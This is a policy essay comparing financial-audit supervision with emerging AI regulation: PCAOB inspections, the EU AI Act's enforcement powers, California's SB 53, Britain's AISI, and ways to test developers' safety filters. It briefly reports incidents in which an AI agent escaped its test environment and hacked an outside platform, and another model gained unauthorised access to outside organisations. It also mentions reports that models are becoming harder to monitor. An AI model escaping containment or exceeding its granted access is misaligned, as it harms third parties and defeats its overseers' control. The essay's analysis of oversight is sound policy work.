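The United States inspects auditors rather than rechecking company accounts in this way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, inspects firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors review the auditors' working papers for selected parts of an audit and interview the staff, but they do not redo the audit, as PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* explains. *Understanding the PCAOB's Latest Inspection Results*, from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, reports that inspectors select only about 2% of the audits performed by the firms they inspect every year. The inspections therefore matter mostly for their effect on the other 98% of audits.

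Inspections by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, seem to improve some audits that the inspectors did not examine. Aobdia (2018), in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, found that after inspectors recorded a serious deficiency, the firm put more effort into that client's audit and into other audits by the same office or partner. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign audit firms that the PCAOB inspects because some of their clients are listed in the United States. The first inspection also improved these firms' audits of clients that were not listed in the United States, across 55 countries. By analogy, a regulator that finds a bad test of one AI model might lead the developer to improve its tests of other models.

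But Aobdia also found that after an audit passed inspection, auditors put less effort into later audits of the same client, and the quality of the client's financial reporting fell. Auditors tended to drift towards the lowest standard that inspectors would accept. A regulator should therefore recheck some of the controls that passed.

Audit firms also inspect their own work, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* reports that teams can often predict which audits the firm will check and concentrate their effort on those. Effort returns to its old level after a good rating. It rises after a bad one, but the client's financial reporting then improves only if the PCAOB has not judged the firm's internal inspections deficient. These findings give any supervisor reason to be cautious about relying on a firm's internal checks.

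Another problem is that inspectors mostly pick complex and risky audits, which helps them find faults but makes it hard to tell how common faults are. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* points out that if these faults are unrepresentative, fixing them may do little for a firm's other audits. Firms may also resist costly fixes, because higher fees and more critical opinions could lead clients to dismiss the firm.

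Even good inspection results can be hard to interpret. The share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency at the four largest firms was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At one of them, Ernst & Young, it fell from 37% to 5% in two years. Inspectors examined 64 audits at each firm. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, puts the odds that chance alone produced the 2025 improvement across the four firms at 1 in 14,000.

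What remains is better auditing, softer inspection or some of both:

recorded deficiency rate = share of audits that are deficient × chance that a deficiency ends up in the report

Even if 25% of audits were deficient in both years, the recorded rate would have fallen from 20% to 8% if inspectors had flagged 80% of the deficient audits in the first year and 32% in the second. Kramer suspects that inspections became softer. The government had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and the PCAOB did not publish a study explaining the improvement, although it had published one the year before. Kramer admits that this is speculation, and the firms had already been improving for a year. The PCAOB could test the suspicion by removing the dates from some old audit files, mixing them with new ones, and checking whether today's inspectors still record the deficiencies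 that their predecessors did.

The PCAOB may instead start looking more at audit firms' own quality-control systems. In August, PCAOB (2026) posted discussion slides on how to modernise its inspections. The slides were written by staff, who stress that the board has not approved the ideas. In one example, inspectors at a large firm with lower risks would review 10 to 25 audits by the usual methods, plus some extra audits, and could rely partly on the firm's own tests of its controls. The slides include the question "Is independent testing necessary?" If a fifth of a firm's audits were deficient, a random sample of 10 would miss all of the deficient ones about 11% of the time, whereas a sample of 64 would almost never do so. The argument for the change is that inspecting finished audits is reactive. In the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment*, a speaker describes a focus on quality control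 as the key to becoming "a more proactive regulator".

### Checking the system of checking

The accounting scholar Michael Power described this kind of shift in *The Audit Society* (1997). An auditor often cannot observe directly whether a hospital treats patients well or a bank lends wisely, but can much more easily check whether the organisation has a system for monitoring quality and records showing that it operates. Power called this the "control of control". Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit, which takes time from their real work and may not improve it. An audit can then reassure people without anyone having looked at the patients or the loans. Power argues mostly from British institutions and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the behaviour of the auditors in Gujarat fits his account well.

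Some laws deliberately have regulators check a firm's own system for controlling risk. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) compared three kinds of rule. The first tells a factory which equipment to install. The second limits the factory's pollution but lets it choose the equipment. The third, management-based regulation, requires a firm to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and keep records showing that it follows the plan. Food producers, for example, have to identify and monitor the points where contamination could occur.

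Coglianese and Lazer think this approach suits industries in which firms differ a lot and results are hard to measure, because it uses the firm's knowledge where the regulator has little. AI fits this description well, and developers' published safety frameworks are much the same kind of plan. But a firm may use its knowledge to write a plan that sounds good and costs little. Coglianese and Lazer therefore recognise that the government must still be able to tell good planning from bad.

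Such rules can reduce harm. In the 1990s, 14 US states required factories to plan how they would reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals, in most cases without requiring them to carry out the plan. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without these laws. Reported releases fell by roughly 30% more where factories had to plan, although the effect had faded after about six years. The result is encouraging because a planning requirement costs little and the officials did not need to know how each factory worked. However, the factories reported their own releases, and nobody rechecked the figures as Duflo and colleagues did in Gujarat, so some of the reported reduction may not have been real.

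Evidence from California suggests that the benefit depends on what inspectors do with the plan. Since 1991, the state has required employers to have an injury prevention programme that covers things like training workers, finding hazards and investigating accidents. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff et al., 2012) found that when inspectors penalised an employer for failing to do one of these things, injuries fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Inspectors did this in only about 5% of inspections. More often, they penalised the employer just for not having a written programme, and the researchers found no clear improvement in safety after that.

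Employers who fail at training may differ in other ways from those who only lack a document, so the comparison is less reliable than an experiment. It is still probably the best evidence available on how inspecting a process differs from inspecting its paperwork. The inspectors who looked beyond the paperwork didn't need exceptional expertise. They could ask what training a worker had received, or what the employer had changed after the last accident.

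### When formal structures satisfy a judge

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how a legal system can come to accept paper compliance. US civil rights law banned discrimination at work in 1964 but specified little about what employers had to do. Employers responded with written policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. These spread until they looked like the normal way to obey the law, and courts then began to treat them as evidence of compliance. Edelman argued that employers had thereby helped shape the standard that judges applied to them.

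Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, searched 1,024 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 for cases in which a judge treated the existence of a structure, such as a grievance procedure, as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it worked. Judges did this more often over time. They were most likely to do it when the worker had little power and when they would otherwise have had to rule on something that could not be observed, such as the employer's motives.

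AI regulators will face a similar temptation. If the law requires "reasonable" safeguards and nobody knows what those are, officials may treat what the leading developers do as reasonable. An examiner can confirm that a developer has a safety committee even without being able to tell whether its filter works well.

### New York's hiring-algorithm law

A law that gives firms too much say over whether it applies to them can leave a regulator without even paperwork to review. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain software for hiring or promotion decisions to have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year. They must also post the results online and tell applicants that they use the software.

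In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audit reports and notices at 391 employers. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

The search cannot show that any of the roughly 95% of employers with no posted report broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no posted report might not use such software, might have decided that the law did not apply, might have ignored the law, or might have put the report somewhere hard to find. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it hasn't.

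The 18 reports found in the search of 391 employers are consistent with very different compliance rates. If the law covered 39 of the employers, 46% of those covered had complied. If it covered 235, fewer than 8% had.

The published audits are not very informative either. Nearly all reported an impact ratio above 0.8. This ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so if 50% of men and 40% of women advance, it is 0.8. US federal agencies have long treated a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not forbid a low ratio, but publishing one could lead to a lawsuit under federal law. The researchers calculated that the maximum fine for not complying was about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more, so employers with low ratios had a good reason not to publish them.

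City officials had little chance of finding this out. The law gave them no power to investigate on their own initiative, so they depended on complaints from applicants, who could not know how an employer weighed its software's output. But the officials also missed visible signs of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's audit of the law's enforcement (2025) reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

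The city would learn more when an employer files no audit if it required every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement, with a brief explanation, that it uses no covered software. Some of the statements would be false, but an investigator can disprove a false statement and a court can punish it. An AI law that lets developers decide which of their models are dangerous enough to need testing should have the same requirement.

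### The American dispute over process findings

US bank supervisors have moved away from judging banks by their procedures. In October 2025, a Federal Reserve memo told examiners to put material financial risks first and not to be distracted by "excessive attention to processes, procedures and documentation". The higher legal threshold for findings at the OCC and the FDIC followed a year later. The Federal Reserve Board planned to cut its supervision and regulation staff by about 30% by the end of 2026, according to press reports.

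Tahyar argues for the change in *Good Intentions — Bad Results*. Tahyar heads the financial institutions practice at Davis Polk, a law firm that advises large banks. In Tahyar's account, supervisors reacted to the 2008 crisis by concentrating on culture, governance and management. Banks then built committees and checklists to satisfy them, kept minutes that read like transcripts, and logged examples of "effective challenge" to prove it had happened. At one point, two-thirds of large financial institutions were rated 3 or worse for management, although their capital and liquidity were strong. Meanwhile, supervisors largely missed the danger from rising interest rates until late 2022.

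Tahyar acknowledges that this last claim rests on conversations with bankers and confidential documents from legal practice, and invites the agencies to disprove it by publishing how many of their findings at the time concerned interest-rate risk. Publishing that number would be a good idea whatever it turned out to be. Tahyar also denies that the agencies are abandoning supervision. Examiners may still use their judgement, and Tahyar reads the priority on financial risk as including operational failures that could cost a bank money.

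The other side replies that weak processes are often the earliest sign of trouble. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, says that governance problems often appear before financial stress and that weak internal controls are an early warning. A bank may look healthy for years because it doesn't know which of its loans are overdue. The slides also warn against losing experienced staff and against doing fewer examinations that compare many banks on one subject, which help supervisors spot outliers.

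The case of Silicon Valley Bank supports both sides. Its examiners filed many findings about procedures, but one set of those findings concerned its planning for a run, and a run destroyed the bank.

Neither side has strong statistical evidence. The slides rely on studies by Beyhaghi and colleagues and by Correia and colleagues, which don't show that findings about process predict failure. On the other side, Agarwal and colleagues got slightly better predictions by giving the management rating less weight. But that rating is an overall impression, so their result doesn't settle whether a much more specific finding, such as that a bank has lost track of its overdue loans, predicts failure.

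The agencies could test the claim with their own records. Among banks with similar finances, they could compare losses over the next five years at those that had a particular kind of process finding and those that didn't. Probably only some kinds of finding would prove to be useful warnings. Without that work, it seems equally careless to treat all process findings as distractions or as early warnings.

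Examiners have less reason to ignore process when they assess a misuse filter than when they assess a bank. Because there is so little data on rare disasters, an AI examiner will have to rely largely on evidence of how the developer looks for problems and what it does when it finds them.

### Telling a working process from a paper one

Nobody seems to have tested a method for telling the two apart, but the studies of auditors and employers suggest several things an examiner could look for.

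A working testing process reports some failures. If a developer's controls had a 10% chance of failing each independent test, they would pass 50 in a row only about 0.5% of the time. A developer that reports 50 passes has better controls than that, runs easy tests or leaves out the failures. Results that cluster just within a limit are also suspicious, as they were in Gujarat, and a supervisor needs only a chart to notice them.

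The price of a real audit also roughly matches the cost of the work. Anyone could have compared the price of an audit in Gujarat with the cost of collecting and analysing the samples. An AI examiner could ask how many hours the testers spent on a filter and how much computing they used. If an outside laboratory billed for three days and reported on 40 languages, the examiner should ask how it tested so many in that time.

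Someone specific has to be responsible for the result. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared efforts to increase diversity among managers at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Training managers about bias, which produces excellent records, did little to increase diversity. Giving a person or committee responsibility for progress worked best, and it made some of the other measures more effective. An examiner can ask who would have to explain a failure of the filter, and whether that person can delay a release.

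The examiner can also follow one recent incident from beginning to end, preferably one the developer did not suggest, and find out who noticed it, what they changed, whether the change reached the version in service, and whether anyone tested it again. The people involved should be able to describe what happened without consulting the manual. The records should have been written at the time, because a risk assessment finished the day after the launch cannot have influenced the decision to launch.

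Finally, results should hold up when nobody expects a check. Audit teams worked harder on audits they thought their firm would inspect, so an examiner should compare scheduled tests with surprise ones. Developers will learn the other signs over time and can fake them by adding a few harmless failures to each report, logging more hours and appointing a responsible officer with no authority. A good result on a surprise recheck is much harder to fake, so an examiner with time for only one of these checks should choose the recheck.

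## The powers and staff of AI regulators

A regulator that wants to run a surprise recheck needs both the legal right to test the developer's system and staff who know how to test it. As of late 2026, no government clearly has both. The European Union has strong legal powers and a new enforcement office. Britain has a respected team of testers but cannot make developers cooperate. American states have mostly required developers to publish and file documents.

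### What the EU can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, all companies that provide general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task) must document them. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, mainly under three articles of the Act.

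Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that providers must keep, plus any further information it needs to judge whether they are complying. That could include the full log of a developer's filter tests. The Commission can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access through the provider's usual software interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. It can also appoint independent experts, so its own staff don't need all the necessary skills. These powers are broad enough to let an examiner repeat the developer's tests or run new ones.

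Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office can therefore use this power only after evaluating the model or appointing someone to do so, and a shortage of evaluators would limit what it can legally order.

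Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. If skimping on a filter saved that developer €30 million, and detection always led to the maximum fine, a 2% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. Real fines would probably be much smaller, at least at first.

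### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received one. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

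The Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, explains that the companies had volunteered documents but the Office judged them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

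In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An official with little technical knowledge can ask most of these questions and notice if an answer is incomplete. Judging whether a company can still monitor its models is much harder and would probably require the AI Office to run tests.

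All of the steps reported by late November were requests for information. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, pointed out that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission is reluctant to act, but several civil society groups and researchers were already urging it to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check claims such as those about computing use and test results.

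Even a well-staffed AI Office would have trouble checking some of the choices behind a result. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which leaves them to decide much of what to disclose and how to justify it. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model for dangerous abilities and counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks it refused.

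Such a choice can change the score considerably. Suppose a model completes 40 out of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 30 and fails at 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 57% if the tester leaves them out. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, because it is more likely to overstate the danger than to miss it. An examiner who reran the test under the same rules would get the same score and might never notice that the tester had made a choice.

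Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers make such choices, and require each developer to explain what it chose. This would suit a regulator with limited expertise, since its staff could compare developers' answers without first deciding which is right. Developers could respond with lawyer-approved boilerplate, so the Office would also need to ask for the score under each alternative.

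Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside AI developers. Its minister Zoltán Tanács also wants an international agreement on developing AI safely (Bede, *Tanács Zoltán*, 2026). An embedded team could watch developers make safety decisions instead of reading about them afterwards. But Article 92 of the EU AI Act provides access for a particular evaluation, so a permanent team would probably need the developer's consent or a new law.

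### The American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use outside evaluators.

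Developers send their confidential disclosures to the California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. The agency receives summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models and, usually within 15 days, reports of critical safety incidents. The public can read developers' safety frameworks but not the incident reports. The agency's first anonymised summary of those reports is due in 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell what developers have reported.

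California's SB 53 does not require anyone to check that developers comply. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, so a developer that saved $30 million by skimping on compliance would still come out ahead after paying one such penalty, even if it was certain to be caught. Lawsuits and bad publicity might deter it more than the penalty would.

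New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers have not yet had to file anything under it. Its oversight office does sit within the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement when she signed the act in December 2025. The office will assess large developers and publish a report every year. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

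The department already examines banks and insurers, so its staff know how to follow up a finding, handle confidential records and deal with a company that is slow to answer. Most AI agencies would be new to this work. But knowing how banks fail does not help much in judging a misuse filter, so the department would still have to hire people who have tested AI systems. The word "assess" could mean anything from reading a developer's filing to running new tests.

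Illinois has also enacted a law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. AEI defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing particular filter tests into law, but a weaker one against checking, because an official can check whether a developer did what its own framework promised without detailed rules about what the framework should contain.

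### "Trust but verify"

The thinking behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, returned to it in *Trust but Verify* (November 2026). On Carnegie's account, the state trusts developers to design their own risk controls, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check developers' claims about their risks and whether their controls work. The evidence also helps lawmakers avoid writing bad rules too early or good ones too late.

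California has done more to build trust than to provide for verification. *Trust but Verify* recommends strengthening the state's system for evaluating and assessing models, making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. It also lists choices officials still have to make, such as how detailed a framework must be and how to sort through incident reports. It nevertheless calls SB 53 a critical first step. Several of its writers, including the lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the 2025 report. ARI notes that Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough".

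The state has since begun to build a system of auditors through two further laws, described in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state approves independent verification organisations. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court can consider an audit by one of these organisations, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The criteria for approving auditors are due by May 2027. From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI to register and meet independence standards. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

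A voluntary scheme shares a weakness with New York City's hiring-algorithm law, under which outsiders couldn't tell why an employer had published nothing. A developer without an audit might have a bad filter, or might just not want to pay for one. In September Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to recommend whether to make independent verification mandatory and place auditors inside developers. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that many governments, including California's, are interested in compulsory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that the most important detail will be who chooses and pays the auditor.

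### Britain's testers

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has tested leading developers' models before release and found dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI relies entirely on developers' goodwill. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access after 17 days. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic also did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before the model's release.

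The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined this arrangement in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee admires AISI's work but stresses that AISI is not a regulator. It identifies ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models, independent verification of developers' safety claims, and powers to restrict or halt a model's release.

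Closing only one of those gaps would achieve less than it seems. If AISI had a right of access but no power to halt a release, it could find a serious flaw in a filter and the developer could still launch the model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes a similar point about the present system, which doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. A power to halt releases would also be risky without independent verification, because ministers would have to rely on the developer's evidence.

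The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing in a BBC interview on 6 December, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that the leading developers are in the United States and China, and that Britain might lose access to their technology if it legislated alone. This is a reasonable worry for a medium-sized market. But relying on goodwill has not secured access either, as the 17-day interruption showed. The EU's experience should eventually show whether developers withhold models from strict jurisdictions, but in September the Commission declined to comment on which versions were available there, as Cornelißen notes.

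### Washington and the charge of regulatory capture

Congress has not given any federal agency powers like the AI Office's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models with the developers' agreement. Euronews' *Washington AI-biztonság felügyeletével foglalkozó kormányzati szerve vezető nélkül maradt* (2026) reports that CAISI lost its leader in November while it was moving closer to the White House. The request to keep models from British testers suggests that the White House can influence developers without a statute, but an informal request can change quickly with politics.

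Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, Mills reports. Developers would face penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A 120-day violation could therefore cost $30 million, which would cancel out the saving in the earlier example. Moses reports that a Department of Justice task force is targeting AI laws, including California's.

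In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a more demanding plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

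David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The phrase usually means that an industry controls its regulator and uses it for its own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. The charge is plausible because compliance has fixed costs. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion and 4% for one earning $500 million. A law could limit this problem by applying only to the most capable models, or by charging developers in proportion to their revenue.

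Capture could also happen through the evaluators. If Anthropic chose and paid them, they would be in the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the reform. The danger would be smaller if a public agency chose and paid them, and moved them to another company every few years. Anthropic may well benefit from the plan, but the plan could still reduce risk. Parts of it would also burden any leading developer, particularly the waiting period and the government's power to stop training.

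### Headcount, pay and budgets

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, policy officials and people who promote the use of AI, according to the European Commission's website. That year the Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help testing models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If one skilled evaluator costs €250,000 a year including overheads, €9 million would pay for 36 years of work, or roughly one year for each company that received a request in August. Mätzler notes that the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

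AISI is better staffed for technical work. In 2025, its website listed more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. By comparison, the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan alone in 2012.

AISI's job adverts in 2025 offered roughly £65,000 to £145,000, while leading American developers advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares in the company. AISI has still attracted excellent people, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Some researchers accept lower pay for public work they think is important, and early access to unreleased models may also help attract them. If so, an agency that lost this access might also lose staff.

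The careers of people who worked on *Trust but Verify* are a small example of the competition for staff. One contributor has since moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise to both government and industry, but a state agency with only one or two specialists is badly hurt when one leaves.

Financial supervisors have had longer to prepare for AI, but many still feel unprepared. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 148 supervisors around the world, in which 54% reported that they were not sufficiently able to assess or oversee AI tools and models. The supervisors were assessing themselves, so the true share could be higher or lower.

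### Whether AI tools narrow the gap

AI could make up for some of the missing staff. AISI publishes Inspect, free software for testing AI models, which other governments' institutes and independent evaluators already use, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. If a developer supplied its tests in a format Inspect could run, an examiner could repeat all 2,000 filter tests in an afternoon without writing much code.

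New tests are more valuable, and AI makes those cheaper too. A regulator could have a model translate the 2,000 requests into 40 languages and disguise each translation in five ways, which gives 400,000 requests. Running and scoring them at 5 cents each would cost $20,000.

The hard part is deciding which answers are dangerous. Suppose the filter lets through 400 of the 400,000 requests, or 0.1%, and a second AI model scores the results. If this scorer catches all 400 but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless results, it produces about 4,000 false alarms, and only 9% of the answers it flags are dangerous. At ten minutes each, an expert would need about 18 weeks to check every flagged answer. Checking a random 200 of them would take less than a week and give a fair estimate of the filter's miss rate, provided the scorer had caught everything. AI therefore reduces the number of people needed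 to run tests much more than the need for someone who can recognise a dangerous answer.

Supervisors have been slow to adopt these tools. Fernández and colleagues report how far financial supervisors had got with generative AI in 2025:

| Stage | Share of supervisors |
|---|---|
| Not yet applicable to their work | 36% |
| Initial exploration | 30% |
| Pilot projects | 16% |
| Limited use | 16% |
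| Sustained use | 2% |

In the survey, 30% of financial firms had fully deployed generative AI and another 43% used it in particular teams. Supervisors' main obstacles included poor data, old computer systems, a shortage of skilled staff and the need to defend their decisions in court. The survey is about a year old, and adoption has probably risen since. One of the organisations behind it also owns a platform for government technology, so it has an interest in presenting the gap between firms and supervisors as urgent.

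The tools save time where supervisors use them. One central bank's AI agent cut a review of supervised firms' risks from a week to less than a day, and Italy's market regulator, CONSOB, cut its analysis of misleading environmental claims from four hours to ten minutes. Both tasks involve sorting through documents, which is less demanding than judging whether a control works, and a human analyst can check the output quickly.

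A regulator also needs a source for its AI. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics (2025), explain that financial authorities are reluctant to use commercial systems, especially foreign ones, because confidential data might leak. Building their own system could cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that an authority work with a domestic supplier and connect its AI directly to the AI systems of the firms it supervises to test how those systems respond.

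AI regulators have a worse version of this problem because the companies with the best models are the ones they supervise. If a regulator tested a developer's filter with the developer's own model, the developer might be able to see the tests in advance. The model might also share the filter's blind spots, especially if the developer trained both on similar examples, in which case a good result would be weak evidence. A competitor's model would be more independent, but the competitor could learn confidential details about the filter and would benefit if the filter failed.

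Regulators would probably find it most practical to use several models. A regulator could run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers to write and store secret tests, and use commercial models only for less sensitive work. The open-weight model might be weaker than the system under test, but that matters less for writing variations on known attacks than for judging the answers, which weaker models did badly in the debate experiments. The regulator should also include some answers that experts have already judged, to measure how often each scorer is wrong.

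Some regulators have chosen to review firms' testing instead. In the UK Financial Conduct Authority's AI Live Testing programme, officials hold workshops with financial firms, study the firms' AI systems and point out gaps in their testing. *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* explains that the officials do no hands-on testing and do not approve the systems. The programme has already run into a problem with AI agents, which can take so many paths through a task that no firm can test them all before release. Cheaper testing helps a supervisor cover more of those paths, but the supervisor also needs the right to keep testing after the system is in use.

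## Outside assessments of AI developers' claims

Researchers, non-profit testers and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have checked developers' claims, as regulators do. Their methods range from reading published documents to spending months inside a company. Nearly all of the deeper work has depended on developers' permission.

### Scoring published safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks using only what the developers publish. Their 65 criteria came from the practices of older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered four equally weighted subjects: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with measures such as filters, and governance. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and up to 100% on one it addressed fully, and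 "may consider" earned less than a firm promise.

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately set an ambitious standard, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a developer is negligent. A more useful figure is 54%, the score a developer would get by copying the best existing answer on every criterion. For governance, copying the best answers would give 75%, compared with a median of 20%, so most developers could promise far more without inventing anything new. For analysing risks, it would give only 39%, which suggests that nobody has yet written down a good method.

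Some of the omissions are basic enough that an official could find them without knowing how to train a model. No developer described a proper process for discovering kinds of risk not already on its list. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored 0% on involving internal audit. Four researchers scored a little over 100 pages of policy.

However, the scores measure what developers promise, which can differ from what they do. xAI had promised to share its test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. Another developer might do more than it writes down. A company could also score well for defining a danger threshold that is too high ever to matter. The ranking depends on what the scorer counts. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% and 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which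 looked at wider evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI and disclose that it had helped write the framework that came third.

A generalist would probably learn most by comparing two versions of the same framework. The draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its hacking ability. A supervisor doesn't need technical expertise to notice that a threshold is missing and ask why it was removed.

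### Four levels of assurance

An official who reads an outside audit also needs to know how much the auditor accepted without checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state this by giving each audit one of four levels.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors see | What they could detect | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through its usual interface, with its filters on or off; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
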